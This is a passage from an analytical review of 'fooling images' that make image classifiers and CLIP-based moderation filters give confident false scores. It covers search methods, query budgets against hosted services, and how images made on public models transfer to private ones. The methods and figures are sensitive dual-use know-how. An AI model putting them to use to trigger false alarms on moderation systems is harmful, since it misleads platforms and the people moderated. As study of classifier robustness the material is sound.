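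SPOOF changed 1.25% of the pixels on ResNet-50, 2.35% on AlexNet and 3.62% on ViT-B/16. This means that roughly one attempt in 80 raised the score on ResNet-50, compared with about one in 28 on ViT-B/16, so improvements seem easier to find on the transformer. On LeNet, SPOOF reached a score of 99.68% with 21.08% of the pixels changed, but that is only about 165 pixels because a digit image has 784.

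### What the median hides

SPOOF's median score on ResNet-50 is 98.02%, which means it scores at least that much on half of the 1,000 classes. Its mean score is 79.53%. Since the upper half of the classes must average between 98.02% and 100%, the lower half must average between 59% and 61%.

How SPOOF compares with the older methods also depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. On ResNet-50, it beats the pattern networks by 16 points on the median and about seven on the mean. On AlexNet, it trails raw-pixel evolution by three points on the median and 18 on the mean. Gupta and colleagues describe SPOOF as generally matching or exceeding the older methods, which is fair for the medians in their main comparison. Raw-pixel evolution is still the better choice for the hard classes on AlexNet, though it takes longer to run. On ViT-B/16, SPOOF's median (99.61%) and mean (99.41%) are nearly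 equal, so there are few hard classes.

The mean can also be higher than the median. With 8,000 queries on AlexNet, raw-pixel evolution has a median of 25.89% and a mean of 37.83%, because a minority of classes reached very high scores while most stayed low.

Gupta and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of classes that an attack fools within its budget. For raw pixels on ResNet-50 with 8,000 queries, the rate is 81.34%, at a median confidence of 28.67%. Success here evidently means only that the target class scored highest, which among 1,000 classes can happen at a confidence of 29% or less. In a filter with two outputs, the winning class always has more than half, and a platform that flags at 0.9 requires much more. The confidence figures therefore matter more for moderation than the higher success rates.

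### The same question for CLIP

CLIP has no fixed classes, so the comparison needs a different measure. Freiberger and colleagues compared their images for the ten artwork titles with the artworks themselves. They then used a related model that takes smaller images to make a second set, matched to 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For this set, they counted how many real photographs of those classes scored lower than the synthetic images.

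| Image | Similarity to the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 targeted classes | Photographs outscored, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Photograph changed by up to 15 levels | 0.45 to 0.49 | 99.76% | 88.63% |
| Search in a generator's latent space | 0.32 to 0.38 | 97.92% | 74.02% |
| The real artworks, each with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 | | |

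ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, or 1,250 for 25 classes. The image from gradient ascent outscored all but one of them, and the image from latent search outscored all but 26. The latent search did less well on the artworks than the percentages suggest. For Velázquez's *Las Meninas*, its image and the real painting both scored 0.33 to two decimals. Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the lack of gradients and to the decoder, which restricts the pictures the search can reach. The experiment changes both at once, so their effects can't be separated.

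The last column shows classes that the search did not target. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that the images matched these classes because ImageNet's labels come from a tree of related words. They tested this with the subterms of "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". An image aimed at half of the subterms scored only slightly lower on most of the others. An image aimed at a few sensitive concepts would therefore probably score well on related concepts, although they did not test this.

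The number of captions has a limited effect on success. The average similarity held up until about 75 target classes and then declined slowly. Even images aimed at all 1,000 classes at once scored at least as well as most real photographs. The team also made new images for three other models. A version of CLIP with a convolutional network was somewhat more resistant, and the fooling images only matched the scores of real photographs. On BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same general kind, they scored clearly higher than the photographs.

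Altered photographs did poorly at triggering false alarms when each pixel could change by at most 10 levels out of 255. Tests on small images usually set this limit at 8, so the changes researchers normally study would not have been enough. Freiberger and colleagues take this as a sign that their images have to leave the natural image manifold.

The minimum change may be 10 levels for an image that has to match many captions at once, but it could be lower for a single caption. Stanislav Fort showed in 2021 that small changes to a photograph can make CLIP match it with one chosen wrong label. A nudity filter has at most a few closely related targets, so the minimum change needed to trigger it is probably less than 10 levels.

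A small change to an image can also lower a high score. When the researchers blurred a 75-by-75-pixel square, about 5% of the picture, the similarity fell by 0.1 to 0.2 wherever the square was. The image made by gradient ascent would still score above the real artworks after such a loss, but the altered photograph, at about 0.46, would end up roughly level with them. The latent-search image had the lowest score but seemed to withstand blurring better, possibly because its patterns are coarser. Platforms often crop or shrink uploads, so the method that scores best in the laboratory may not work best in practice.

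### Tests from 2026

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran gradient ascent from random noise on a larger set of models. On a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, they reached a similarity of 0.6, higher than anything in the artwork experiment, though they targeted one caption at a time. They note that white noise scores about 0.25 for vague captions such as "an image of a cat", not far below the 0.3 or so of a real photograph, but only about 0.17 for long, detailed captions. White noise may therefore score close to a real match for the short concepts on a filter's list, and a threshold set between the two scores would then be easy to cross.

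They also ran the search on 18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, with a target of 90% confidence. It failed for only two of the 180 combinations of network and class, both on networks trained on deliberately altered pictures to resist attack. Such networks typically assign 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, so the search usually produced images that they classified with more confidence than real ones. For some of the more resistant networks, the researchers had to add noise or momentum to the search. They also left out networks whose defences hide the gradient, because the search would have taken far too much computation. The near-perfect record therefore covers only networks on which following a gradient was practical.

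*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) is the closest thing to a SPOOF experiment on models that match images by meaning. The search starts from a white canvas and tries to bring its embedding close to that of a caption, an image, or both. The models include CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv3, a recent encoder that learned from images without captions. The retrieval test compares the finished image with a bank of possible targets and checks whether the intended one ranks at or near the top. On the CLIP model used to make them, the images passed 93.9% of the time by the stricter of two measures and 98.4% by the looser one. However, ranking first among the targets in a bank is easier than passing an absolute threshold, which is what Stable Diffusion's filter uses.

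### When a better picture is a worse false positive

All of these comparisons count a higher score as more success. For a false positive the picture also has to lack the prohibited content, and the method affects that too. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, kept the CLIP objective and changed how the program stores the picture:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(P_r) )

Here P_r is an image of r by r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The program enlarges every P_r to full size and adds them together, and the tanh function keeps the total within the range of valid brightness. Changing one number in a low-resolution P_r changes the colour of a whole patch, so the search can build broad shapes without coordinating thousands of separate pixels.

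The researchers compared three versions of the method. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding random shifts and noise, and scoring with three CLIP models instead of one, gave some structure but no coherent scene. Also adding the layered representation produced recognisable pictures of volcanoes and of Cambridge on a winter night after only 100 steps. The researchers compare the pictures by eye and give no similarity scores, so we can't tell whether the recognisable ones scored lower. They also mention that some CLIP models worked badly for reasons they could not find.

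Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used the layered representation on Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model. They made pictures by targeting the model's internal representation of a word, such as "Jupiter", at one of seven layers. They then asked GPT-5 to guess what each picture showed, with a hint about the category. From layer 1, GPT-5 named more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons. It recognised almost none of the famous people or nationalities at any layer, and at layers 15 and 20 recognition collapsed for nearly every category. Recognition did not collapse when the team repeated the animal test on another model, InternVL 3, so the choice of layer can matter much more on one model than on another. They warn that people would struggle to recognise many of the pictures that GPT-5 identified.

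Neither team was looking for false positives. If someone used the layered search to target a filter's nudity category, it might well draw a naked body, which the filter would be correct to flag. Direct pixel optimisation makes worse pictures, so it would probably be better at causing false alarms. Both teams also found that the search sometimes produces images containing the target word, and Fort and Whitaker had to steer it away from text. Flagging a picture of the word "nude" would be an odd kind of false positive, because the filter would in a sense have recognised the word correctly.

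### From research classifiers to a filter

None of the models in these experiments is a moderation filter, and most are old. AlexNet dates from 2012, ResNet-50 from 2015, ViT-B/16 from 2020 and CLIP from 2021. They are still relevant, since open_nsfw was developed from an ImageNet classifier and several other filters use CLIP, but the numbers need some adjustment before they can be applied to an upload filter.

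Success also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Anyone with the open_nsfw model file can run 50,000 images through it quickly. At the 100 requests a day that Hive allows on its demonstration version, the same search would take 500 days, and even the 13,700 queries that were enough for ViT-B/16 would take 137 days. Amazon's service by default reports no label with a confidence below 50%, so a search starting from a blank canvas would have no score to improve until an image reached that threshold.

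The starting point also differs. In the ImageNet runs, SPOOF starts every class from the same black canvas. The classifier's probabilities for that canvas add up to 1 across 1,000 classes, so the average class starts at 0.1%. A moderation filter with two outputs may give a black image a score far above or below that.

The hardest part of applying ImageNet results to a moderation filter is going from 1,000 classes to one. An ImageNet average describes how the search does on a typical object, but a filter has a single class, trained on a particular collection of explicit and harmless pictures. On ResNet-50, SPOOF scored above 98% on half of the classes and averaged about 60% on the other half, and the ImageNet results don't show which half a nudity class would belong to.

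## Why do classifiers give confident scores to images that resemble nothing?

The searches described so far leave the network unchanged and only find images that it already scores highly. The cause must therefore lie in how training shapes the network's output across all possible images, including the many that no camera would produce. Researchers have proposed several overlapping causes, none of which fully explains the scores on its own.

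### Probable class, improbable picture

Nguyen and colleagues put the difference between two kinds of model at the centre of their leading hypothesis. A discriminative model learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative model learns p(x, y), the probability of the image and the label together, and this also yields p(x), the probability of the image itself. Ordinary classifiers are discriminative. Bayes' rule shows what they leave out:

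p(explicit | x) = p(x | explicit) p(explicit) / [p(x | explicit) p(explicit) + p(x | safe) p(safe)]

Suppose that the two labels are equally common, and that a patch of static has a probability of 10^−5000 among explicit pictures and 10^−5003 among safe ones. It would almost never occur in either collection, but it is 1,000 times as likely among explicit pictures, so p(explicit | x) is 0.999. That is correct if the picture must have come from one of the two collections. The tiny value of p(x), the static's overall probability, would show that it is unlike the pictures in both, but Bayes' rule divides by p(x), so the score doesn't reflect this.

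A real network only approximates this formula, and only where it has training examples. Training penalises wrong outputs only on the training images, but the network gives scores to every possible array of pixels. The boundaries between classes therefore extend into regions of pixel space that contain no photographs, and a class may cover far more of that space than its training images do. An image deep inside a class's region can get a confident score for that class even if it is far from every photograph of it.

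If this explanation were complete, a generative model should do better, because it could discount a label whenever p(x) is low. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a generative model of handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of digits in which each pixel had changed by up to a quarter of the brightness range. Their test used altered digits and applied no discount for a low p(x), so it doesn't show whether discounting would help with images that resemble nothing. The model's estimate of p(x) can also be wrong, which is a more serious problem. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) cite reports of generative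 models that assign high probability to images quite unlike their training data.

The argument also can't fully explain why high scores are so easy to find. It shows that a network can make confident mistakes, but a network could divide up the whole space and still give middling scores far from its training data, and many do. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a filter trained on equal numbers of explicit and safe pictures, that guess is 0.5, well below a 0.9 threshold.

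### Many tiny contributions

Goodfellow and colleagues found the cause in linearity. They use the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would put in none of the categories, and treat fooling images as examples of it. Networks are nonlinear in principle, but designers choose components that behave almost linearly because those are easier to train. In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value moves by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight, the score rises by

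ε × m × n

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The change to any one pixel stays small, but the total grows with n.

Suppose a filter computes only a weighted sum of its input values. Its input is a 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours, which makes 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. For a plain grey image, with every value at 0.5, the filter's "explicit" logit is 2 lower than its "safe" logit.

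| Image | Change in the gap | Explicit score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0 | 0.12 |
| Each value moved 1 level out of 255, following its weight | +0.59 | 0.20 |
| Each value moved 8 levels, following its weight | +4.72 | 0.94 |
| Each value at 0 or 1, following its weight | +75.3 | above 0.9999 |
| Each value at 0 or 1, at random | typically ±0.19 | 0.10 to 0.14 |

No single value contributes more than 0.0005 in any row. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the last two pictures would both look like static, but the chosen pattern moves the gap almost 400 times as far as the random one because its contributions all add up, while those in random static mostly cancel. The effect is larger for fooling images than for adversarial examples because only the pixel range limits ε.

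Goodfellow and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of random Gaussian noise through classifiers of handwritten digits and counted an error whenever any digit scored above 0.5. A small neural network made errors on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors. A shallow linear classifier made errors on 59.8%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near certain stored points, made none. That fits their explanation well, though RBF networks also generalise poorly to ordinary pictures. The test somewhat favoured their explanation, because about two thirds of the values in Gaussian noise fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a digit's pixels, and a linear model gives its most extreme outputs to extreme inputs.

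The false positives were also spread very unevenly across classes. The network trained on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs labelled 49.7% of its false positives as frogs and none as airplanes, ships or trucks. The researchers could also target a chosen class by moving the noise a single step along the gradient, which worked every time for frogs and trucks and 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They concluded that thousands of generations of evolution were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the stripes and symmetry in the evolved images came from the search method.

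Linearity isn't sufficient to cause these scores, however. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a toy problem with two classes of 100-by-100-pixel images, which a linear classifier separates perfectly. Changing an image from one class in the direction of the weights turns it into a genuine member of the other. The changed image doesn't fool the classifier, because the weights point along the real difference between the classes. Linearity therefore explains how small contributions reach a high total, but not why the direction in which they add up means nothing to a person. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks in many small steps work better than a single large step, which should not happen if networks are close to linear over that distance.

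### The ReLU theorem

Hein and colleagues turned part of this argument into a proof. It covers networks built with ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The layers may be fully connected, convolutional or residual, with average or maximum pooling. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum plus a constant for each class. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the network is exactly linear within each one.
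2. Take almost any image x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The result moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that has left one can never re-enter it. As there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. The gap between the leading class and any other is α times a positive number, plus a constant. It grows without limit as α grows, and softmax turns it into a confidence as close to 1 as one likes.

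The only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in the last region, and identical weights are very unlikely in a normally trained network. For example, if the gap between the outputs of a two-output filter is 0.5α − 3, the class that ends up ahead scores 0.08 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.999 at α = 20.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the effect by experiment. They multiplied uniform noise by the smallest factor α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. They then cut every value above 1 back to 1 to make the results valid images again. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these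 still got more than 95% confidence.

This experiment is good evidence that bounded images can have the same problem, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. Scaling noise between 0 and 1 by α = 8.1 and then clipping it leaves only about 12% of the values below full brightness. The result is a white image with scattered darker and coloured dots, much like what SPOOF would produce from a white canvas.

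The researchers measured the same networks' confidence on smooth noise, made partly by scrambling the pixels of training images, before and after a search that could change each value by up to 0.3. The table gives the average score of the highest-scoring class.

| Trained on | Its own test images | Noise | Noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
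| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

Confidence falls on noise, as the work on predictable extrapolation would suggest, but not to the 10% (or 1% for CIFAR-100) that would indicate a uniform guess. The two sets of findings are compatible because confidence can fall on typical strange images while staying high on the worst ones that can be found, which are the ones that matter for fooling images.

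The theorem has two further limits for moderation filters. It guarantees a confident score for some class, but which class depends on the direction, and it could just as well be "safe". It also covers older convolutional designs better than newer ones. Transformers such as the one in most CLIP models multiply signals together and rescale them, so they aren't piecewise linear and the proof doesn't apply to them.

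### How much of image space belongs to one class

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the regions directly. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as every possible image that the network confidently assigns to the class:

PM(c) = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of pixel values. For ImageNet they lowered the threshold to 0.8, and for CLIP they used a similarity of 0.6 with the caption.

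Nobody can list all these images, so they sampled them by gradient ascent from uniform noise between 0 and 1, stopping as soon as the score passed the threshold. They repeated this up to a million times per class and measured how the samples spread out, mainly with the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

The λs are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples' coordinates along different directions are uncorrelated. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 3. If they vary in only two directions, with variances 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance is in one direction.

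| Model | Pixel values per image | Spread of the class region | Spread of real photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the WideResNet and about 20 for real photographs. This measure underestimates large dimensions when the number of samples is limited.

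The researchers also gave CLIP the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The images found for it spread out just as much as those for bedrooms, and both sets looked like noise. A region can evidently be this large without corresponding to any concept. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the researchers call the problem "exponential misalignment", meaning that the network classifies exponentially many images as bedrooms that no person would.

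They argue that this also explains why a search succeeds so easily from any starting point. In a simplified model, the class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the image space, and the expected squared distance to it from a random image is

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each of these adds 1/6, the variance of the difference between two random values. The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid extends, and counts only when the random image lies beyond its edge.

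For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, and the researchers drew the radii evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For d = 20, √(20/6) is only 1.8, less than R, so the second term is zero and the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509. The squared distance between two random images is 512, so the region is hardly closer than another random image. For d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. The paper gives about 50 for this case, perhaps because the formula used here treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. With either number, the region is much closer than a random image.

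Both numbers are too large to explain adversarial examples by themselves, though. An attack that can change each value by up to 8 levels out of 255 can move an image a squared distance of at most 3. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Eighteen networks

If the hypothesis is right, networks that resist attack should have smaller class regions. Salvatore and colleagues compared their 18 CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images on which a strong set of attacks fails to cause a mistake. Robust accuracy was clearly negatively correlated with the spread of the regions, and the pattern held for a smaller set of ImageNet networks. Even the most robust networks had an average spread of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs. The distance from random noise to the region also increased with robustness, from almost nothing to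 about 600.

A few samples from the robust networks were recognisable. The researchers showed one sample per class for four networks:

- The network with 0% robust accuracy produced only noise.
- So did a network with 43.21%, whose class regions had spreads between 1,397 and 3,016.
- At 60.04%, a dog and a horse were recognisable, from regions with spreads of 307 and 289.
- At 71.07%, a horse, a dog and a deer were recognisable, with spreads of 140, 133 and 80.

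On ImageNet, the robust networks produced textures and parts of objects. The researchers took this as a sign that networks classify images more like people do as the networks' class regions shrink towards the size of human concepts. That is plausible, but they had few examples and judged them by eye.

### What a search from noise can measure

The largest participation ratios, which belong to the ordinary networks, mostly describe the starting noise. A search that starts from noise and stops at the threshold barely moves when the threshold is close, so its samples are still mostly noise, which spreads out in every direction by construction. For N samples of pure noise with equal variance in D directions, the participation ratio is about D / (1 + D/N). With a million samples, this is 3,063 for 3,072 values and about 130,800 for 150,528 values. The figures for the WideResNet and ResNet-50 almost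 exactly match these, and the CLIP figure is a little higher. The ratio falls short of D because the number of samples is limited. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measure is strongly biased when samples are few.

The search does show that images the classifier confidently labels "cat" or "truck" lie close to practically every random starting point. Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs of other classes and found similar, slightly shorter distances, so this closeness doesn't depend on starting from static.

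The search can't show how much of the space a region fills, because a set can lie close to every point and still have very little volume, like a fine mesh that runs through a whole room. The ten regions for CIFAR-10 can't overlap, because only one class at a time can score above 0.9, so on average each fills at most a tenth of the space. The samples also don't represent the region fairly. The cat region includes photographs of cats that the network recognises with confidence, but a search from noise almost never reaches one, so a set of noisy samples doesn't mean that the region contains only noise.

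The correlation with robustness is probably also partly built in, because a robust network's output changes little when pixels change slightly. A search therefore has to travel further to reach the threshold and loses more of the original static, which lowers the spread. Most of the networks with high robust accuracy got it from training on attacked images, which could shrink the regions and improve robustness separately. The study did not test whether reducing the spread directly improves robustness.

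*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) started from a training image of another class instead of noise, and changed it only along d random directions. Two flat surfaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space around them, as two planes do in a room. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so if a search in d directions reliably reaches the target class, the class region must have about 3,072 − d dimensions. For a standard network, fewer than 72 directions were enough to reach a score of 50%. Every class region therefore has more than 3,000 dimensions, which supports the claim that the regions are enormous.

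Fort and colleagues' results don't support the claim that large class regions are a defect. In their study, class regions had more dimensions in networks that were wider, were trained on more images, or coped better with noise and other corruptions. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which learn nothing general, had smaller regions. The two studies found opposite trends, most likely because coping with random corruption differs from resisting a deliberate attack, and because the earlier networks weren't trained against attacks. The size of a region alone therefore doesn't show whether a classifier is good or bad.

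### The gap between pictures and words

CLIP and similar models also have a modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who named it in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP places images and texts in two completely separate areas of the space they are supposed to share. All vectors in that space have length 1, and the centres of the two groups are 0.82 apart.

The researchers trace the gap between image and text embeddings to initialization and training. An untrained network already squeezes all its outputs into a narrow cone, and the image and text encoders start with different random weights, so their cones differ. Training then pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, but this doesn't close the gap at the settings CLIP uses. When the researchers trained one model from an ordinary start, the distance between the two groups of embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When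 they first moved the groups together, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75, so training can open a gap even where almost none existed.

Others disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap appears even in an idealised simulation without the proposed causes, and attributes it to this kind of training. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and images that carry more information than their captions. Nobody seems to dispute that the gap exists, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as pronounced in models of this type.

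Freiberger and colleagues hold the gap between images and captions partly responsible for fooling images. They reason that a real photograph can get only so close to its caption, so it scores about 0.3, while an image that no camera would produce isn't tied to the area where photographs lie and can move closer to the captions than any photograph does. When they shifted images and captions towards each other, their existing fooling images mostly stopped working. New images made against the shifted model still outscored many photographs, which suggests that the gap is only part of the cause.

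A rough calculation supports this. If every image and every caption kept the average separation of 0.82, the highest possible similarity would be 1 − 0.82²/2, or about 0.66. The gap alone would therefore allow similarities well above 0.3, and the rest of the shortfall must have another cause, such as captions that mention only a little of what a photograph contains. An image could also reach the 0.6 of Salvatore and colleagues without crossing the gap.

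Among the filters built on CLIP, this explanation fits Stable Diffusion's best, because its fixed thresholds must be low enough for real pictures to cross. Q16 only compares two distances, so a gap that affects both equally should largely cancel out. LAION's detector doesn't compare images with text, so the gap between them can't explain its false alarms.

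## Does an image made for one model fool another?

An image transfers when it also fools a model that wasn't used to make it. This hardly matters for a filter such as open_nsfw, because an attacker can search on the filter itself. With a hosted service, a direct search is slow or impossible, so the attacker can instead make the image on a public model and upload it. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) defines a strict version of this attack, in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models and sends nothing to the target while making the image. If images transfer well, keeping a model private does little to protect it.

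The transfer rate doesn't have to be high. Suppose that 6% of the images made on a public model also trigger the service, and that each succeeds or fails independently. Someone who uploads 100 of them then has a 99.8% chance of at least one false alarm. At a rate of 0.6% the chance is still about 45%. (Independence is a generous assumption, since images made on one model for one class probably tend to succeed or fail together.)

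### Swapping images between networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer with images from pattern networks. They trained two copies of the same ImageNet network from different random starting weights, evolved 1,000 images on each, and showed each network the other's images. The second network gave the same top label as the first for 62.8% of images in one direction and 65.9% in the other. Chance agreement would be about 0.1%, so the two networks have a lot in common.

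The scores carried over much less well. Only 5.0% and 7.2% of the images got at least 99% confidence for the same label from both networks. These figures are more relevant to a platform that blocks images scoring above 0.9, because it acts on the score, but they probably understate how well the best images transfer. In the main AlexNet experiment, half of the images scored below about 88% on their own network. If that was also true here, half of the images could not have reached 99% on both, and the rate among the others was at least 12%.

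The pattern was different with handwritten digits. Only 43.3% and 48.7% of the images kept their label, against 10% expected by chance, but 27.3% scored at least 99% on both networks. More than half of the digit images that kept their label were classified with near certainty, compared with about a tenth of the ImageNet ones. A nudity filter with two outputs is closer to the digit network in its number of classes, so confident mistakes might carry over between nudity filters more often than the ImageNet figures suggest. However, results from 28-by-28-pixel digits are weak evidence for this.

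Transfer fell sharply when the architecture also changed. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's top label on 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. Both models were trained on the same photographs, whereas a commercial service probably differs from any public model in its training data and list of classes as well as its architecture, which could lower the rate further.

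Nguyen and colleagues also searched for images that scored highly on the average of three networks. After only 4,000 generations, they had images averaging 90% or more for 231 classes. Each network must have given these images at least 70%, so they fooled all three. The median image averaged 65.2%, but it may not have fooled all three, because two networks at 98% and a third near zero would give about the same average. This may have happened often, since two of the three, CaffeNet and AlexNet, have almost the same design. The experiment shows that images which fool several networks exist and are easy to find. It doesn't measure transfer, because the search used all three networks and the researchers did not test the images on a fourth.

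There are no comparable figures for images that look like static or scattered dots. Gupta and colleagues scored each image only on the network it came from, and the 2015 tests that swapped images between networks used only pattern-network images.

### White's prints

White's prints seem to transfer far better between models. White made the tick print using six networks (InceptionV3, MobileNet, NASNet, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19), then ran a photograph of it through seven other ImageNet networks, which also gave it high scores for "tick". On one of the seven, InceptionResNetV2, the print outscored all fifty of ImageNet's validation photographs of ticks. White made a print of an electric fan using four networks, and nine others gave it "electric fan" as the top label.

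These results are striking, but the unseen networks were not very different from those in White's ensemble. InceptionResNetV2 combines ideas from the Inception and ResNet families, and the ensemble included one of each. All thirteen networks had learned from the same photographs. White proposes the term "whiteboard attack" for an attack on a completely unknown model, perhaps one with an architecture not yet invented. The claim about future architectures has little support so far. DenseNet, which White gives as an architecture that did not exist when the tick print was made, had been published by 2017, before the print.

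A bigger problem is that White shows the prints that worked without saying how many designs failed, whereas the percentages from Nguyen and colleagues cover every image they evolved. We therefore can't tell how much better the prints transfer.

White also tried some prints on commercial systems:

- Google's image service labelled the cello print a cello, and suggested a cellist as well.
- Amazon's service labelled the same print as art or modern art, or possibly an ampersand. (As a description of the object in the photograph, this is the better answer.)
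- A phone app that detects hot dogs accepted a hot dog print more often than not, with the photograph cropped in various ways.
- White trained several networks on more than a thousand photographs of eyes and used them to make a new drawing. Google's service gave White's drawing the labels "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash".

The eye drawing is the most interesting of these for moderation, because White built the training set and Google's is unknown. But it is only one drawing, and an eye is among the easiest things to suggest with a few shapes. The prints White later aimed at nudity filters don't help answer this question, because White adapted the program to target those particular services.

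### Captions that nobody targeted

With CLIP, an image can also transfer from one caption to another within the same model. An image that Freiberger and colleagues made for 25 ImageNet classes also scored higher on the other 975 class names than most real photographs of those classes did. The image from latent search averaged about 0.27 on the untargeted names, with most scores between 0.2 and 0.3, and scored about 0.30 on its 25 targets. Its scores on the untargeted names had almost the same spread as those of real photographs with their correct labels.

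This could matter for a filter that uses a public version of CLIP with a private list of concepts. An attacker could make an image for a few likely words and hope it also matches the words on the list.

It is less clear how closely related the words have to be. The researchers' explanation, that many of ImageNet's labels are related, fits their results for kinds of dogs and vegetables. But one caption in the artwork experiment suggests a more general effect. The three fooling images made for ten painting titles scored between 0.22 and 0.27 with the caption "Random noise image", which no search had targeted, while the paintings scored between 0.12 and 0.18. Two of the fooling images look rather like noise, so their match may be fair, but the third was an altered photograph. Perhaps fooling images move closer to captions in general, as one would expect if they exploit the gap between pictures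 and words.

The fooling images for BLIP and SigLIP are no evidence of transfer between models, because Freiberger and colleagues made new ones for each.

The paper includes a small test of transfer between two versions of one model, the original CLIP and a copy with images and captions shifted towards each other. The gradient-made image that outscored nearly all the photographs on the original outscored only 3.2% on the shifted copy. Transfer from the more resistant shifted copy to the original worked well. An image made on the copy outscored 63.2% of photographs there and 76.64% on the original. The other two search methods gave the same pattern with lower numbers.

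### Why some images carry over

Two networks trained on the same photographs agree on most photographs, because training pushes both towards the same labels. On other kinds of images, nothing forces them to agree, and the score can depend on accidents such as the starting weights or how far apart a layer places its filters. Pixel noise that raises the score probably exploits such accidents. White's search shifted the ink layers, changed the lighting and tilted the paper, so a design that relied on exact pixel values would have lost its score during the search. Switching to another network is a little like changing the viewing conditions again, because the new network samples the picture on a different grid and weighs colours differently. It seems reasonable that a design that keeps its score under varied viewing conditions would often score well on another network too.

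The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison by Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*. They ran two searches on the same ResNet-50. The first, DeepDream, used the usual penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. Their own method, DeepInversion, added a penalty based on statistics that the network already stores. Many convolutional networks contain layers that keep a running mean and variance of each feature over the training photographs. The penalty for a batch of images x is

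R(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − μ_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − σ²_l‖

where l runs over the layers, μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the batch's feature means and variances, and μ_l and σ²_l are the stored ones. This keeps the search near the training photographs without needing any of them. The table gives the share of images that each network assigned to the intended class.

| Network | DeepInversion | DeepDream |
|---|---|---|
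| ResNet-50 (used for the search) | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
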